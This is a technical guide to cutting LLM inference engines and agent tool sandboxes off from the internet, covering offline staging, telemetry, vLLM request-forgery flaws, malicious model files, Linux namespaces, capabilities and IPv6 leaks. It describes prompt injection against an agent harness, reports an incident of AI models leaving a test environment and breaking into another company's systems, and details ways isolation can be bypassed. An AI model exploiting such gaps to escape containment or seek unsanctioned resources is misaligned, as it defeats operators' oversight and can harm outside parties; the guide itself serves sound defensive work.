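# Network isolation for model inference: cutting an inference engine off from the internet, and what stays open

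## What is being isolated, and from what?

An inference engine is the server program that loads the weights of a trained language model (the billions of numbers that training produced) and turns requests into output. vLLM, llama.cpp and NVIDIA NIM are well-known examples. Network isolation means running the engine where it has no path to the internet, or only the few paths that its operator has chosen. Companies often isolate an engine so that they can put confidential client files and source code into prompts without any of it leaving the premises. Some operators also want to prevent outside code from getting in while the model is running.

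The engine is often only one part of the system. An agent combines a model with software that carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command or fetching a page. Those commands should run in a tool sandbox, a restricted environment separate from the engine. An operator can easily think of the engine and sandbox as one thing, "the model", and disconnect one while leaving the other online.

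### Some networking terms

A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine, with its own files and usually its own network settings. It still shares the kernel with its host. Docker and Podman are programs that start and manage containers.

A network interface connects a machine or container to a network. It can be a physical card or a virtual one that the kernel provides. An interface normally has an IP address, the number to which other machines send data. A port is a second number that identifies one program at that address. The address 127.0.0.1, called loopback, always means the machine or container itself, so a program that listens only there accepts no connections from other machines.

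A route is an entry in the kernel's table of where to send packets for a given range of addresses. The default route covers every destination that no other route covers, and it normally leads to the internet. A firewall is a set of rules for accepting or dropping traffic by address, port and direction. DNS translates names such as docker.com into addresses, and a resolver is the service that answers these lookups. A proxy is a server that relays traffic for another program. A reverse proxy does this on the server's side, accepting clients' requests and passing the permitted ones to the engine.

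According to Docker's *Networking overview*, containers can make outgoing connections by default, and if the host has internet access, they have it too without further configuration. This outgoing traffic is called egress, and stopping it takes a deliberate step.

### One request, there and back

*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes an installation at the security company Synacktiv in enough detail to follow a request through it.

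1. A user opens the chat page at port 8080 on their own machine. An SSH connection (an encrypted remote login) carries the request through a gateway, which checks the user's identity, to the server.
2. On the server, the reverse proxy nginx listens on port 80 of the loopback address only. It compares the request's method and path with a list of eleven permitted combinations and refuses everything else with an error.
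3. nginx passes a permitted request to llama.cpp through a Unix socket, a connection point between processes on one machine that looks like a file.
4. llama.cpp runs in a container without a network connection. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), generates the answer one token at a time and writes it back to the socket.
5. nginx returns the answer over the SSH connection that the user opened.

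The engine never opens an outside connection. The client starts the exchange and the answer returns along the same path, so an engine can do its basic job without a route to the internet.

The list in step 2 is an allow-list, which refuses every request not on it. Senges recalls that llama.cpp once had a `/slots` endpoint (a path on the server that triggers a particular function) that leaked prompt data. An allow-list keeps users away from such an endpoint even if the operator has never heard of it.

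### One action, from text to a running program

An agent's action takes more steps. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides it into five. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs code with the input from that call, then sends the result back in a second request, and the model replies with a final answer or more calls. Only the third step, running the code, has any effect outside the conversation, and the application performs it: "you must execute it and return the result."

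The same division holds for an engine that a company runs itself. A tool call is text in an agreed format, and it has no effect until another program acts on it. In the example in vLLM's *Tool Calling*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the server returns a function name, `get_weather`, with a place and a unit of temperature. A line of Python on the client's side then finds the function of that name and runs it. In automatic mode, vLLM extracts the call from the model's raw text unless the developer asks for strict formatting.

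Suppose the tool is a command runner instead of the weather function, and the model writes a call containing `pip install` and a package name (pip is Python's package installer). The engine returns the call as text, like any other output. The agent's software reads it and starts pip in the tool sandbox, where pip looks up the name, opens a connection and downloads the files. All of this traffic leaves from the sandbox, under the sandbox's routes and firewall rules, so removing every route from the engine doesn't stop the download. Sealing the sandbox also doesn't stop the engine from fetching files from the web itself, so the engine and the sandbox need separate boundaries.

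There are exceptions to the rule that the engine only produces text, and an operator should look for them before relying on it:

- vLLM has a `--tool-server` option, off by default. In its demo setting, as vLLM's *Security* explains, model-written Python runs in a Docker container that has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach the host's network.
- mistral.rs' *Enable shell execution* documents an option that lets the server run shell commands, inside an operating-system sandbox by default on Linux and macOS.
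- llama.cpp has added built-in tools behind a `--tools` option, and a later change to llama.cpp's *server* lets an operator move those tools to another host or into a separate Podman container.

The last of these restores the separation that built-in tools take away.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar split, made for a different reason. In an early design, one container held the sandbox, the credentials and the harness (the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls). A prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions planted in text that the model reads, then only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's engineers moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials beyond the sandbox's reach. They had considered giving the agent weaker credentials instead, but that would have relied on a guess about what the model could not do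 with them. This is a company's account of its own product, with no attack tests to support it, but the reasoning seems sound. It also applies to networks, where leaving a connection open because the model probably won't find a use for it relies on the same kind of guess.

In their design, some tools call outside services through a proxy outside the sandbox, so blocking the sandbox's egress does not stop those calls. The operator has to limit them at the proxy.

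### Three different aims

People who ask for an isolated model can mean quite different things by it.

One aim is to keep prompts and weights from leaving. Senges gives Synacktiv's goal as eliminating the risk of data leaving over the network. The company runs gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, so only its prompts are secret. A company that has trained its own model has both to protect. At one kilobyte per second, the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which take up about 60 GiB, would take about two years to leak, while a password in a prompt would take a fraction of a second. Small leaks therefore matter much more for prompts than for weights.

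Another aim is to keep out payloads, meaning code, packages, model files or instructions from outside. Blocking egress also stops downloads, since a download begins with an outgoing connection, but it does not stop payloads that arrive another way, such as on a disk or inside a prompt. vLLM's maintainers warn that the engine loads files from its cache directories without verifying their integrity, and that some of the file formats can execute code. Anyone who can write to such a directory may therefore be able to run code in the engine without a network connection.

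The remaining aim is to limit who can reach the engine. Removing the route to the internet does little about this inbound traffic, because everyone on the local network may still have access. vLLM's `--api-key` option protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. A caller without the key can still run the model through `/invocations` and, depending on the configuration, halt it through `/pause` or alter it through `/update_weights`. vLLM's maintainers recommend a reverse proxy with an allow-list, similar to the one at Synacktiv. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* also recommends a reverse proxy, because that engine's endpoints have no access restrictions or encryption, and suggests listening on loopback alone where only local programs need the engine.

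### Where the trouble comes from

An inference engine's default settings can let it connect to the internet without anyone meaning harm. If a request to vLLM contains the web address of an image, the engine fetches the image from any domain unless the operator has set a list of permitted ones. The llama.cpp server can download a model by name, and Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists an `--offline` option that prevents network access, which the operator has to add. Restrictive settings like these are enough for a program that doesn't try to get around them, and so is removing its network route to the internet.

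A malicious dependency or model file is harder to deal with because the operator installs it willingly. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) relays a report by the security company HiddenLayer about one such case on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models. The repository held a loader script that downloaded the harmful program from elsewhere only when someone ran the script, so a scan of the repository's files would have missed that program. On a machine without outbound network access, the loader would still have run, but the download would have failed.

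An engine is compromised when an attacker gains control of the server process. A careless operator can leave vLLM open to attack in several ways. Its development mode exposes an endpoint that executes arbitrary internal commands. The PyTorch component it uses for communication between processes can listen on every network interface and accepts connections without checks. Once an attacker's code runs inside the engine, it can read the prompts in memory and use whatever network access the engine has. An `--offline` option doesn't help at that point because the attacker's code can ignore it, but a limit outside the process, in the kernel or in the cabling, still holds.

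Finally, an agent may seek resources that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). To contain such an agent, an operator needs a limit enforced from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change it. A boundary that contains a program with a careless default setting may not contain an agent, because an agent can try something else when its first attempt fails.

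### Degrees of isolation

Isolation comes in degrees, and each leaves something connected. The table applies equally to an engine and to a tool sandbox.

| Degree | What the operator does | What still connects it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered egress | Keeps a route outward but permits only listed destinations | Every permitted destination, anything those destinations pass on, and usually name lookups |
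| Internal network | Gives the container an interface but no route beyond its own network | Other containers on that network, any of them that also has a second network, and often the host |
| No network interface | Leaves the container only its own loopback | Unix sockets, shared directories, devices such as the GPU, and the host's kernel |
| Physically separate machine | Connects no cable or radio to any outside network | People with access, and the disks on which they bring in models and updates |

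The container that connects an internal network to the outside deserves the most attention. Docker describes the usual pattern, in which a frontend container connects to both an ordinary network and an internal one, while the backend services connect only to the internal one. The backends have no route out of their own, but they share a network with the frontend, which does.

Real installations mix degrees of isolation, and people use the terms for them loosely. Senges describes the goal as "fully air-gapped" instances, though "air-gapped" normally means that a machine is physically separate. Synacktiv built a container with no network connection, on a server that has no internet access but that staff reach over SSH. This protects strongly against leaks to the internet, but the server is still connected to other machines.

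The engine and the sandbox can be isolated to different degrees. Synacktiv's first version had no agent, so the engine needed only a socket. A sandbox in which an agent builds software will usually need at least an internal network with a package mirror, a server that supplies approved copies of packages, unless the operator installs every package beforehand.

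## Which internet connections does an inference engine make, and how can it run without them?

An inference engine does not need an internet connection to answer a request, but an ordinary installation opens several, most of them before the first user arrives. If an operator removes the internet route without dealing with these connections, the engine may hang or fail to start. The settings in the table come from Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* and vLLM's documentation. Most are environment variables, which are named values set outside a program that it reads when it runs.

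| Connection | When it happens, and what triggers it | What stops or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | At deployment, when Docker or Kubernetes (a system that runs containers across many machines) doesn't find the image locally | An image archive or an internal registry |
| Weights and tokenizer files | At start-up, when the engine doesn't find them on disk | A local path to the model, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, or `--offline` in llama.cpp |
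| Check for a newer version of the model | At each load through Hugging Face's libraries, even with a full cache | `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` or `local_files_only=True` |
| Code from the model's repository | At load, if the model needs its own Python files and the operator permits them | `NIM_TRUST_CUSTOM_CODE` at its default, off |
| Adapters (small add-on files of weights) | At intervals, if the operator gave NIM a remote source and a refresh interval | A local path in `NIM_PEFT_SOURCE`, or no value |
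| vLLM's usage statistics | At start-up, then every ten minutes | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` |
| Usage statistics of Hugging Face's libraries | While a program uses the libraries | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` |
| Images, audio and other files | When a user's request contains their web address | `--allowed-media-domains`, which limits vLLM to listed domains |
| Web search | When the model calls the browser tool in vLLM's demo tool server | Off unless the operator passes `--tool-server demo` |

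According to Hugging Face's *Installation*, the company's Transformers library compares the cached model with the copy on its site at every load and downloads the newer one if they differ. A model can therefore change between restarts without anyone deciding to update it. By default, the library also sends a logged-in user's access token with its requests.

vLLM's usage reports contain the cloud provider, the processor and GPU types, the amount of memory, the vLLM version and the model's architecture. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* describes the data as anonymous and free of sensitive information. The published example contains no prompts, though some companies would rather not disclose their hardware either. vLLM writes each record to `~/.config/vllm/usage_stats.json` before sending it, so an operator can read exactly what would leave. Text Generation Inference, an engine from Hugging Face,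 reports only when it runs in a Docker container, as Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* explains, so an operator who moves it into a container for the sake of isolation switches the reporting on.

NIM is commercial software, but it can start without checking a licence online. NVIDIA's offline procedure starts the container with no outbound access and no API key, and NVIDIA lists no setting for an online licence check. The API key is for downloading models.

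### Why a setting is weaker than a network block

An offline setting affects only the code that reads it. `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's library from contacting the company's site, but it doesn't stop vLLM's usage reports, which separate code sends to a different server. The library accepts only 1, ON, YES and TRUE as true, so `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=enabled` leaves it online.

A network block applies to every program behind it, whatever the program's settings. A setting can fail even when the software isn't malicious, as happened with vLLM's fetching of media.

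Because vLLM fetches these files itself, it is open to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server connect to an address the outsider can't reach. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how vLLM would connect to any address a user supplied, including internal addresses and its own loopback address. The Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL (2025) rates the flaw as high-severity and lists every version from 0.5.0 up to the fix in 0.11.0 as affected. The remedy was the `--allowed-media-domains` option.

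The option itself had a vulnerability, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026). vLLM used one Python library to check whether a domain was on the list and another to make the request. The two libraries interpreted a backslash in an address differently, so a request could pass the check and then go to a host that wasn't on the list. Until vLLM 0.14.1 fixed this, an operator could have set the list exactly as documented and still been exposed. A kernel rule against all outgoing traffic would have stopped any such request to the internet, because the kernel acts on a packet's destination IP address, after both libraries have processed the text.

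vLLM's security guidance now pairs the list with `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`, since a permitted site could otherwise redirect the engine to a forbidden one. The list also covers batch jobs, and vLLM rejects any remote file above 256 MB by default. These settings don't control what a permitted site supplies. The example list in the guidance includes github.com, where anyone can publish files.

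OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* (2026), the record of the first flaw, argues against leaving the problem to the software that manages a group of engines. That software can't easily distinguish the connections vLLM makes for its own purposes from those caused by a user's request, which complicates any filtering rule. This difficulty applies while the engine still downloads its model at start-up. If the operator supplies every file beforehand, the engine has no legitimate reason to contact the internet, and the rule can block all internet connections.

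The domain list is still worth setting on an engine without internet access, because the engine may be able to reach other internal services and the cloud metadata service, an address where a cloud machine can often get its own credentials. Users who need to send an image or a recording can put the file itself in the request as a `data:` URL, so the engine doesn't have to fetch it.

### Staging, step by step

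Staging means collecting and checking everything on a connected machine and then moving it to the isolated one. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* divides the work into a connected phase and an air-gapped phase. For a NIM container made for one particular model, it goes like this:

1. On the connected machine, the operator sets the download key, `NGC_API_KEY`, and runs `list-model-profiles`. A profile is a validated combination of model variant, numerical precision and division of the model among GPUs.
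2. The command `download-to-cache -p`, followed by the profile's identifier, downloads the model into a directory on the host. Without `-p`, NIM chooses a profile to suit the GPU it finds, which may be the wrong one if the isolated machine has different hardware.
3. The command `create-model-store` optionally extracts the cached files into an ordinary model directory.
4. `docker pull` fetches the container image, and `docker save` writes it to an archive.
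5. The operator moves the archive and the model directory across, for example by an SSH copy or on a USB drive.
6. On the isolated machine, `docker load` unpacks the image.
7. The operator starts the container with the model directory mounted and `NIM_MODEL_PATH` pointing to it. `NGC_API_KEY` and `HF_TOKEN` stay unset.

On Kubernetes, step 4 often involves more than one image. NVIDIA's installation package can add a helper container that uses a general-purpose image, `buildpack-deps:bookworm`, and the package's test routine needs another image. If the operator copies only the NIM image, the helper's image will be missing on the isolated side.

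NVIDIA's command for step 7 does not isolate the container. It uses Docker's ordinary network and publishes a port, so the container is offline only if the machine is.

Another variant, which NVIDIA calls model-free, lets the operator choose the model at start-up. If `NIM_MODEL_PATH` is a remote address, the first start must happen on a connected machine, where NIM writes a description of the model into its cache. Later starts can reuse that description without a connection if the operator mounts the same cache. Using a local path removes the need for a connected first start.

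To test the result, NVIDIA has the operator check the engine's health, list its models and send a short prompt. For a stronger test, the operator applies a Kubernetes rule that blocks all outbound traffic, restarts the engine and repeats the checks. The restart is essential because an engine that is already running has finished its downloads and would pass. NVIDIA permits exceptions for name lookups and the private registry where the cluster needs them, but each exception reopens a path that the operator must control.

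### Mirror registries, and images that lack their weights

Red Hat uses a standing connection instead of a one-off transfer. The operator lists the required images in a configuration file, and the `oc mirror` command copies them into a mirror registry, an internal server that stores container images. The registry runs on a bastion host, a gateway machine between the internet and the disconnected cluster. Red Hat also packages model weights as container images of 10 to 100 GB, so the same command moves the engine and the model. When the engine starts, a helper container copies the weights from their image to a directory the engine reads. Custom models need a separate transfer to a storage volume.

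This makes updates much easier than carrying a disk, but whoever controls the bastion host can supply images to the cluster. A firewall should let the cluster reach only the registry's port on that machine.

Mirroring the engine's container image often isn't enough to run it offline. *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (damocelj, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, explains that images from Hugging Face or NVIDIA typically contain the engine without its weights. The container downloads the weights when it starts, which keeps the image small and lets several models share it. A registry that caches images never receives the weights, and the download fails on an isolated cluster.

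The post demonstrates two solutions. The first is to build a new image with the weights inside. The operator then has a single object to check and move, but must rebuild a very large image for every model. The post's build command passes the Hugging Face token as a build argument, which can remain readable in the image's history; Docker's secret mounts avoid this problem.

The second option is to keep the weights on a shared drive. damocelj downloaded the files on a virtual machine with the same type of GPU as the cluster and copied them to the drive, where several engines could read them. The virtual machine has internet access and can write to the directory the isolated engine loads its model from, so an attacker who takes it over could replace the weights. The cluster should mount the drive read-only, and the operator can shut down the virtual machine between updates.

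damocelj also compares this kind of cluster with one behind a filtering firewall, and calls the firewall "a fail-open mechanism" because one wrong rule can let data out. That seems right for a rule set that many people edit over several years. But the isolated cluster in the post still receives images through a cache that draws on public registries, so somebody has to decide what the cache may fetch.

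### Pinned versions, checksums and signatures

An operator who has tested one version of a file needs to be sure of running that same version. NVIDIA's commands name release 2.0.10, but Red Hat's example uses the server image tagged `latest`, which is whatever the publisher uploaded most recently, so two people who follow it a month apart may stage different software. A numbered tag is better, but the publisher can move it to a different image. A digest is safer still because it is a hash (a short number computed from a file's contents) that changes if anything in the image changes. For models, Hugging Face's tools can download a specific revision, and identifying the revision by its full commit hash has the same effect.

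The operator can do the same for ordinary files with checksums. After checking the files on the connected machine, the operator computes a SHA-256 hash for each one and saves the list. On the isolated machine, `sha256sum -c` recomputes the hashes and reports any mismatch, which reveals files that were damaged or altered on the way. The operator should move the list separately from the files, because anyone who can change both can make them match.

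A digital signature can show who made the original file, which a checksum can't, provided the operator already has the publisher's public key from a trustworthy place. Companies can also sign files themselves after approving them, and set up the isolated side to reject any file without that signature.

None of this shows that a file is harmless. The fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face would have passed a checksum test, because the operator would have received exactly the malicious files that its author uploaded.

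### When the model file is the payload

Some file formats for model weights can contain instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which older PyTorch model files use. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function named in the file. Python follows these steps as it reads the file, so a malicious file can run a command before the model has answered anything. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse most such calls by default, but an operator or a library can turn that protection off.

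Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. It begins with a list of its arrays, giving each one's name, type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The program that reads it can still have bugs. An operator who has a choice should stage safetensors files and reject pickle.

A repository with safe weights can still include Python files that define an unusual model or tokenizer. NIM loads them only if the operator sets `NIM_TRUST_CUSTOM_CODE`, and vLLM's equivalent is `--trust-remote-code`. If a model can't run without its own code, someone has to read that code during staging and pin the revision they read. The chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model sees, is also worth checking because anyone who edits it can add hidden instructions to every prompt.

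Code can also arrive in vLLM's caches. To start faster, vLLM saves compiled parts of its program on disk, and it loads cached files without verifying them. vLLM's maintainers advise against copying a cache from an untrusted source. Leaving the compiled cache out of the transfer and letting the isolated machine build its own is simpler, though the first start will be slower.

vLLM also loads every general plugin it finds among the installed Python packages, unless the `VLLM_PLUGINS` variable lists the permitted ones. An extra package in the image can therefore put code into the engine without appearing in the start command.

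A network block won't stop any of this code from running, just as it wouldn't stop the loader in the fake OpenAI repository. Code inside the engine can change the model's answers without any connection.

### What fails when the network disappears

The most common failure is an engine that seems to hang. An old edition of Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* describes this happening behind a firewall, where the program waits and then stops with a connection error because it can't find the files in its cache. If a file is in the cache, Hugging Face's library waits up to ten seconds by default to check for a newer version and then uses the cached file, so a model made up of many files may load correctly but slowly. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` removes the wait and makes a missing file cause an immediate error.

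A program waits for an answer when a firewall silently drops its packets, but it gets an error at once when the machine has no route to the internet.

Name lookups can fail before any download begins. In the forum thread *Huggingface.co name resolution while using vllm docker image*, a user's vLLM container stopped because it couldn't translate huggingface.co into an address. The offline setting wouldn't have helped, because this was the first use of the model and it wasn't in the cache yet. Once the cache is complete, vLLM can load a model by its ordinary name without a network. A user in *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* reports that `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` was enough and that vLLM didn't need the full path to the files.

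Leftover credentials can also cause connection attempts. According to damocelj, an NVIDIA API key in the deployment file triggers an outbound call, which then fails. Keeping the key only on the machine that downloads the model avoids this call and means the key can't leak from the isolated machine.

vLLM also needs to know its own IP address so that its processes can find one another. As the code in vLLM's *network utils* shows, it opens a socket towards one of Google's public DNS servers and looks at which local address the kernel would use. This sends no packet, and the server doesn't need to be reachable, but the kernel does need a route. Without one, vLLM prints a warning and uses 0.0.0.0, which tells a program to listen on every interface and isn't a usable address for other machines to contact. The operator can avoid the guess by setting `VLLM_HOST_IP`. For an engine on a single machine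 with no outside interface, 127.0.0.1 is the natural value to try.

When vLLM can't send a usage report to its server, it records the failure only in its debug log and tries again ten minutes later. The engine still works normally, so an operator can run it for months without noticing that the opt-out was never set. The attempts do show up in the local statistics file, because vLLM adds a record there each time.

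## How does a network namespace remove the route to the internet?

Once every file the engine needs is on local disk, the operator can cut off the engine's network access. On Linux the usual tool is the network namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes their own interfaces, routes and firewall rules. Docker and Podman use namespaces for container networking, but an operator can also create a namespace with a few commands, without a container.

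According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, a network namespace isolates network devices, the IPv4 and IPv6 protocol stacks, routing tables, firewall rules, port numbers and various settings under `/proc/sys/net`. Two programs in different namespaces can therefore both listen on port 8000. A namespace also isolates abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file. Unix sockets that exist as files work across the boundary, so an engine with no network interface can still serve users through one.

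A new network namespace is almost empty. A physical device can be in only one namespace at a time, and Linux puts all of them in the default namespace unless someone moves them, as OpenStack's *Network namespaces* explains. The kernel gives the new namespace only a loopback interface, which the operator has to switch on. In iximiuz Labs' *How Container Networking Works*, a shell in a new namespace shows no other devices, no routes, and none of the host's custom firewall chain. Some machines also show placeholder tunnel devices such as `tunl0` or `sit0`, which do nothing until someone configures them. An empty firewall permits all traffic, so the isolation at this stage comes entirely from the lack of an interface that connects outside the namespace.

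A process inherits its network namespace from its parent, according to the Linux manual pages' *ip-netns(8)*, so any worker processes the engine starts stay inside the same namespace. A running program can also move itself into a new namespace, which sigma star (2023) describes as a way for an application to ensure it can't establish new connections. Connections that were already open keep working, because a socket belongs to the namespace where the process created it. It is therefore safer to start the engine inside the namespace.

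### A virtual cable to the host

To connect a namespace to the host, the operator creates a veth pair, two virtual network cards that behave like the ends of one cable. Arch Linux's *veth(4)* explains that a packet entering one end immediately arrives at the other, and that the link is down if either end is down. The cards have to be virtual because the host's real interface can't exist in two namespaces at once (Mikulėnas, 2023, *How to make services only see only one external network interface*).

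These commands, which need root, put the host at 10.200.0.1 and the engine at 10.200.0.2:

```
ip netns add engine
ip link add veth-host type veth peer name veth-eng
ip link set veth-eng netns engine
ip addr add 10.200.0.1/24 dev veth-host
ip link set veth-host up
ip -n engine addr add 10.200.0.2/24 dev veth-eng
ip -n engine link set veth-eng up
ip -n engine link set lo up
```

The kernel automatically adds a route for an interface's own subnet. The engine's routing table now has no default route. Its only entry covers the 256 addresses beginning with 10.200.0 and leads to the cable.

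That is enough for serving. A reverse proxy on the host can pass requests to 10.200.0.2 and receive the answers because the host's address, 10.200.0.1, is in the same subnet. The engine can also open connections to any program on the host that listens on 10.200.0.1 or on all addresses, such as an SSH server or a database. If one of those programs is a web proxy, the engine can reach the internet through it without a route of its own. The operator can prevent this with a host firewall rule that refuses new connections arriving on `veth-host` but still accepts replies to the reverse proxy.

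### Following one packet

Suppose the engine tries to send data to a server on the internet at 203.0.113.7 (an example address reserved for documentation).

If the namespace has no default route, the kernel finds no matching entry in the routing table when the engine tries to connect to an internet address. It returns the error "Network is unreachable" without sending a packet.

Now the operator adds a default route inside the namespace with `ip -n engine route add default via 10.200.0.1`, and leaves forwarding off on the host. A packet from 10.200.0.2 to 203.0.113.7 crosses the cable to the host, which discards it because the destination isn't one of the host's own addresses and the host isn't acting as a router. The host returns no error, so the program waits until it times out. However, the new route also lets the engine try services that listen only on the host's office-network address,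 because Linux normally accepts packets for any of the host's addresses, whichever interface they arrive on.

Next, the operator turns on forwarding with `sysctl -w net.ipv4.ip_forward=1` on the host, but doesn't set up masquerading. The host looks up 203.0.113.7 in its routing table and sends the packet out through its real network card. The source address is still 10.200.0.2, a private address that routers on the public internet have no route to, so the server's reply gets lost. The outgoing packet and any data in it have still left the machine, even though the namespace looks isolated from the inside because a ping gets no answer and a download hangs.

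How much can leak this way depends on the protocol. A TCP connection, which most downloads use, normally begins with an exchange of packets that carry no content, so it fails before the engine has sent any data. UDP has no such exchange, so its first packet can contain data. A router further along may drop a packet with a private source address or rewrite the address and pass the packet on, and the operator often doesn't control which.

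Finally, the operator adds masquerading. The host replaces 10.200.0.2 with its own address, records the connection in a table, and reverses the change when a reply arrives. The engine now has ordinary internet access. Eduardo (2023), in *How to make services only see only one external network interface*, got an isolated service online in much the same way, with a veth pair, addresses and some rules in iptables, a program for managing the Linux firewall.

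The Containerd Book's *Network Namespaces And Virtual Ethernet* notes that packets leaving the subnet need routing and forwarding, but only sometimes masquerading. Inside a company, if the office routers have a route to 10.200.0.0/24, replies reach the engine without masquerading, so it has two-way access to the internal network.

### What "disabled routing" means

An operator who claims to have disabled routing may have taken any of three measures, and they aren't equally strong.

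| Measure | Where it applies | What it stops by itself | If a process inside can edit its own routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default route | Engine's namespace | Packets to any address outside the subnet | Fails, because one command adds the route |
| Forwarding off | Host | The host passing packets on to other machines | Still holds |
| No masquerading | Host | Most replies from the internet | Still holds, but data can leave |

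Keeping forwarding off is the most reliable of the three controls, because it blocks data in both directions and is set on the host, where the engine can't reach it. Leaving out the default route is still worthwhile, because it gives the engine an immediate error instead of a long wait and keeps it away from the host's other addresses. Leaving out masquerading is a poor control, though it can easily pass a careless test.

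Forwarding is off by default on Linux, but other software often turns it on, including Docker for its ordinary networks and many VPN and virtual-machine programs. If the host already has forwarding on and a broad masquerading rule, only the missing default route keeps the engine from reaching the internet.

For IPv4, the operator can turn forwarding off for a single interface and leave it on for the others. Linux uses the setting of the interface on which the packet arrives, here `net.ipv4.conf.veth-host.forwarding`. According to the Linux Foundation's *ip-sysctl*, changing the global `ip_forward` setting resets the other network parameters to their defaults. The reset includes each interface's forwarding setting, so if the operator turns forwarding off for `veth-host` at boot and Docker later turns it on globally, the engine's packets can pass again. A host firewall rule that drops forwarded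 packets arriving on `veth-host` would still block them.

Any such rule should match the interface rather than the address 10.200.0.2. A process that can edit its own network settings can change its address, but its packets will still arrive on the same interface.

### The right to change a route

Linux splits the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate units called capabilities. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, CAP_NET_ADMIN covers configuring interfaces, administering the firewall and masquerading, and modifying routing tables. The kernel checks for this capability each time a process tries to do one of these things.

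A process that holds CAP_NET_ADMIN only over the engine's namespace can add a default route and delete firewall rules there. It can't turn on forwarding on the host, because that setting belongs to another namespace. An inference engine doesn't need to make any of these changes once its interfaces are ready, so it can run without the capability. Withholding it prevents the engine from changing the routes and firewall rules in its own namespace.

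A process with CAP_NET_RAW can also send packets across the cable without a default route, because it can use packet sockets to write complete packets directly to an interface without consulting the routing table. Docker's default capabilities leave out CAP_NET_ADMIN but include CAP_NET_RAW, so the operator has to drop CAP_NET_RAW explicitly.

The command `ip netns exec engine llama-server`, run as root, looks like isolation but leaves the engine with all of root's capabilities. One of these, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, lets a process enter another namespace, including the host's, so code that took over the engine could simply step back out. The engine should run as an ordinary user:

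```
ip netns exec engine setpriv --reuid=llm --regid=llm \
    --init-groups --no-new-privs llama-server ...
```

Here `llm` is an account with no special rights. A process that gives up a capability can't normally get it back, except by starting a program whose file settings grant extra privileges. The `--no-new-privs` option removes that exception.

The order of the steps also matters. bubblewrap, a sandboxing program for desktop applications, does them in the right order. It switches on loopback and adds the loopback route, then gives up its capabilities, and only then starts the program it is confining (smcv, 2024). That program therefore has a working network setup that it cannot change.

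On many systems an ordinary user can still obtain CAP_NET_ADMIN, but only inside a new user namespace (an environment with its own set of users and privileges). Since Linux 3.8, creating one hasn't required any capability, and the process that creates it holds every capability inside it. The process can then create another network namespace, which starts out empty, but it can't control the engine's existing network. The remaining risk is a kernel bug, since the process can now call networking code that would otherwise be closed to it.

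### IPv6 needs its own treatment

The description of forwarding and masquerading above covers only IPv4, the older of the two versions of the internet protocol. IPv6 has its own routes, its own forwarding switch and often its own firewall rules, so an operator can block IPv4 in all three ways and still leave an IPv6 path open.

In the example, the operator assigned only IPv4 addresses, but by default the kernel also gave each veth end a link-local IPv6 address when it came up. These addresses are valid only on that virtual link, and the host and the engine can use them to reach each other. An `iptables` rule on the host doesn't cover this traffic, because IPv6 rules need the separate `ip6tables` command. The newer nftables system can cover both protocols with a single rule in an `inet` table.

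A default route can also appear without anyone adding it. Routers on an IPv6 network send router advertisements, messages that tell other machines which addresses and default route to use. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *ip sysctl*, an interface with forwarding off accepts these messages by default and learns its default router from them. The bare veth pair in the example receives no advertisements unless the host itself sends them. But administrators often attach the host's end of the pair to a bridge, a software switch, which sometimes also includes the real network card. The office router's advertisements then reach the engine, which can configure itself with a public address and a working default route.

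A bridge of this kind also defeats the IPv4 measures. It passes packets between its ports as a switch does, so the host never routes them, and turning off IP forwarding has no effect. The engine is effectively on the office network. If it has a public IPv6 address, it doesn't need masquerading either, because routers can send replies directly to that address.

The setting `net.ipv6.conf.all.forwarding` is off by default, and for a long time it alone controlled IPv6 forwarding for the whole host. Goller (2025), in *ipv6*, added a kernel setting called `force_forwarding`, which turns forwarding on for one interface even when the global setting is off. Its test connects a sender, a router and a receiver, each in its own namespace, and turns global forwarding off in the router. A ping from sender to receiver should fail until the test sets `force_forwarding` on the router's two interfaces. On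 a kernel with this change, a global value of 0 doesn't guarantee that the host forwards no IPv6 packets. An operator also needs to check `force_forwarding` on `veth-host`, or write 0 to the global setting again, which clears the flag on every interface.

If the engine doesn't need IPv6, switching it off is simpler:

```
ip netns exec engine sysctl -w net.ipv6.conf.veth-eng.disable_ipv6=1
```

This removes all IPv6 addresses and routes from the engine's end of the cable. Applying it to `all` instead would also remove the IPv6 loopback address, which some local programs use. To check the result, the operator should list the addresses and routes with `ip -n engine -6 addr` and `ip -n engine -6 route`. Reading `conf/all/disable_ipv6` isn't a reliable check, because it can be 1 while an interface still has IPv6 addresses. According to the kernel documentation, the value has no particular meaning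 when read.

### Isolation through systemd

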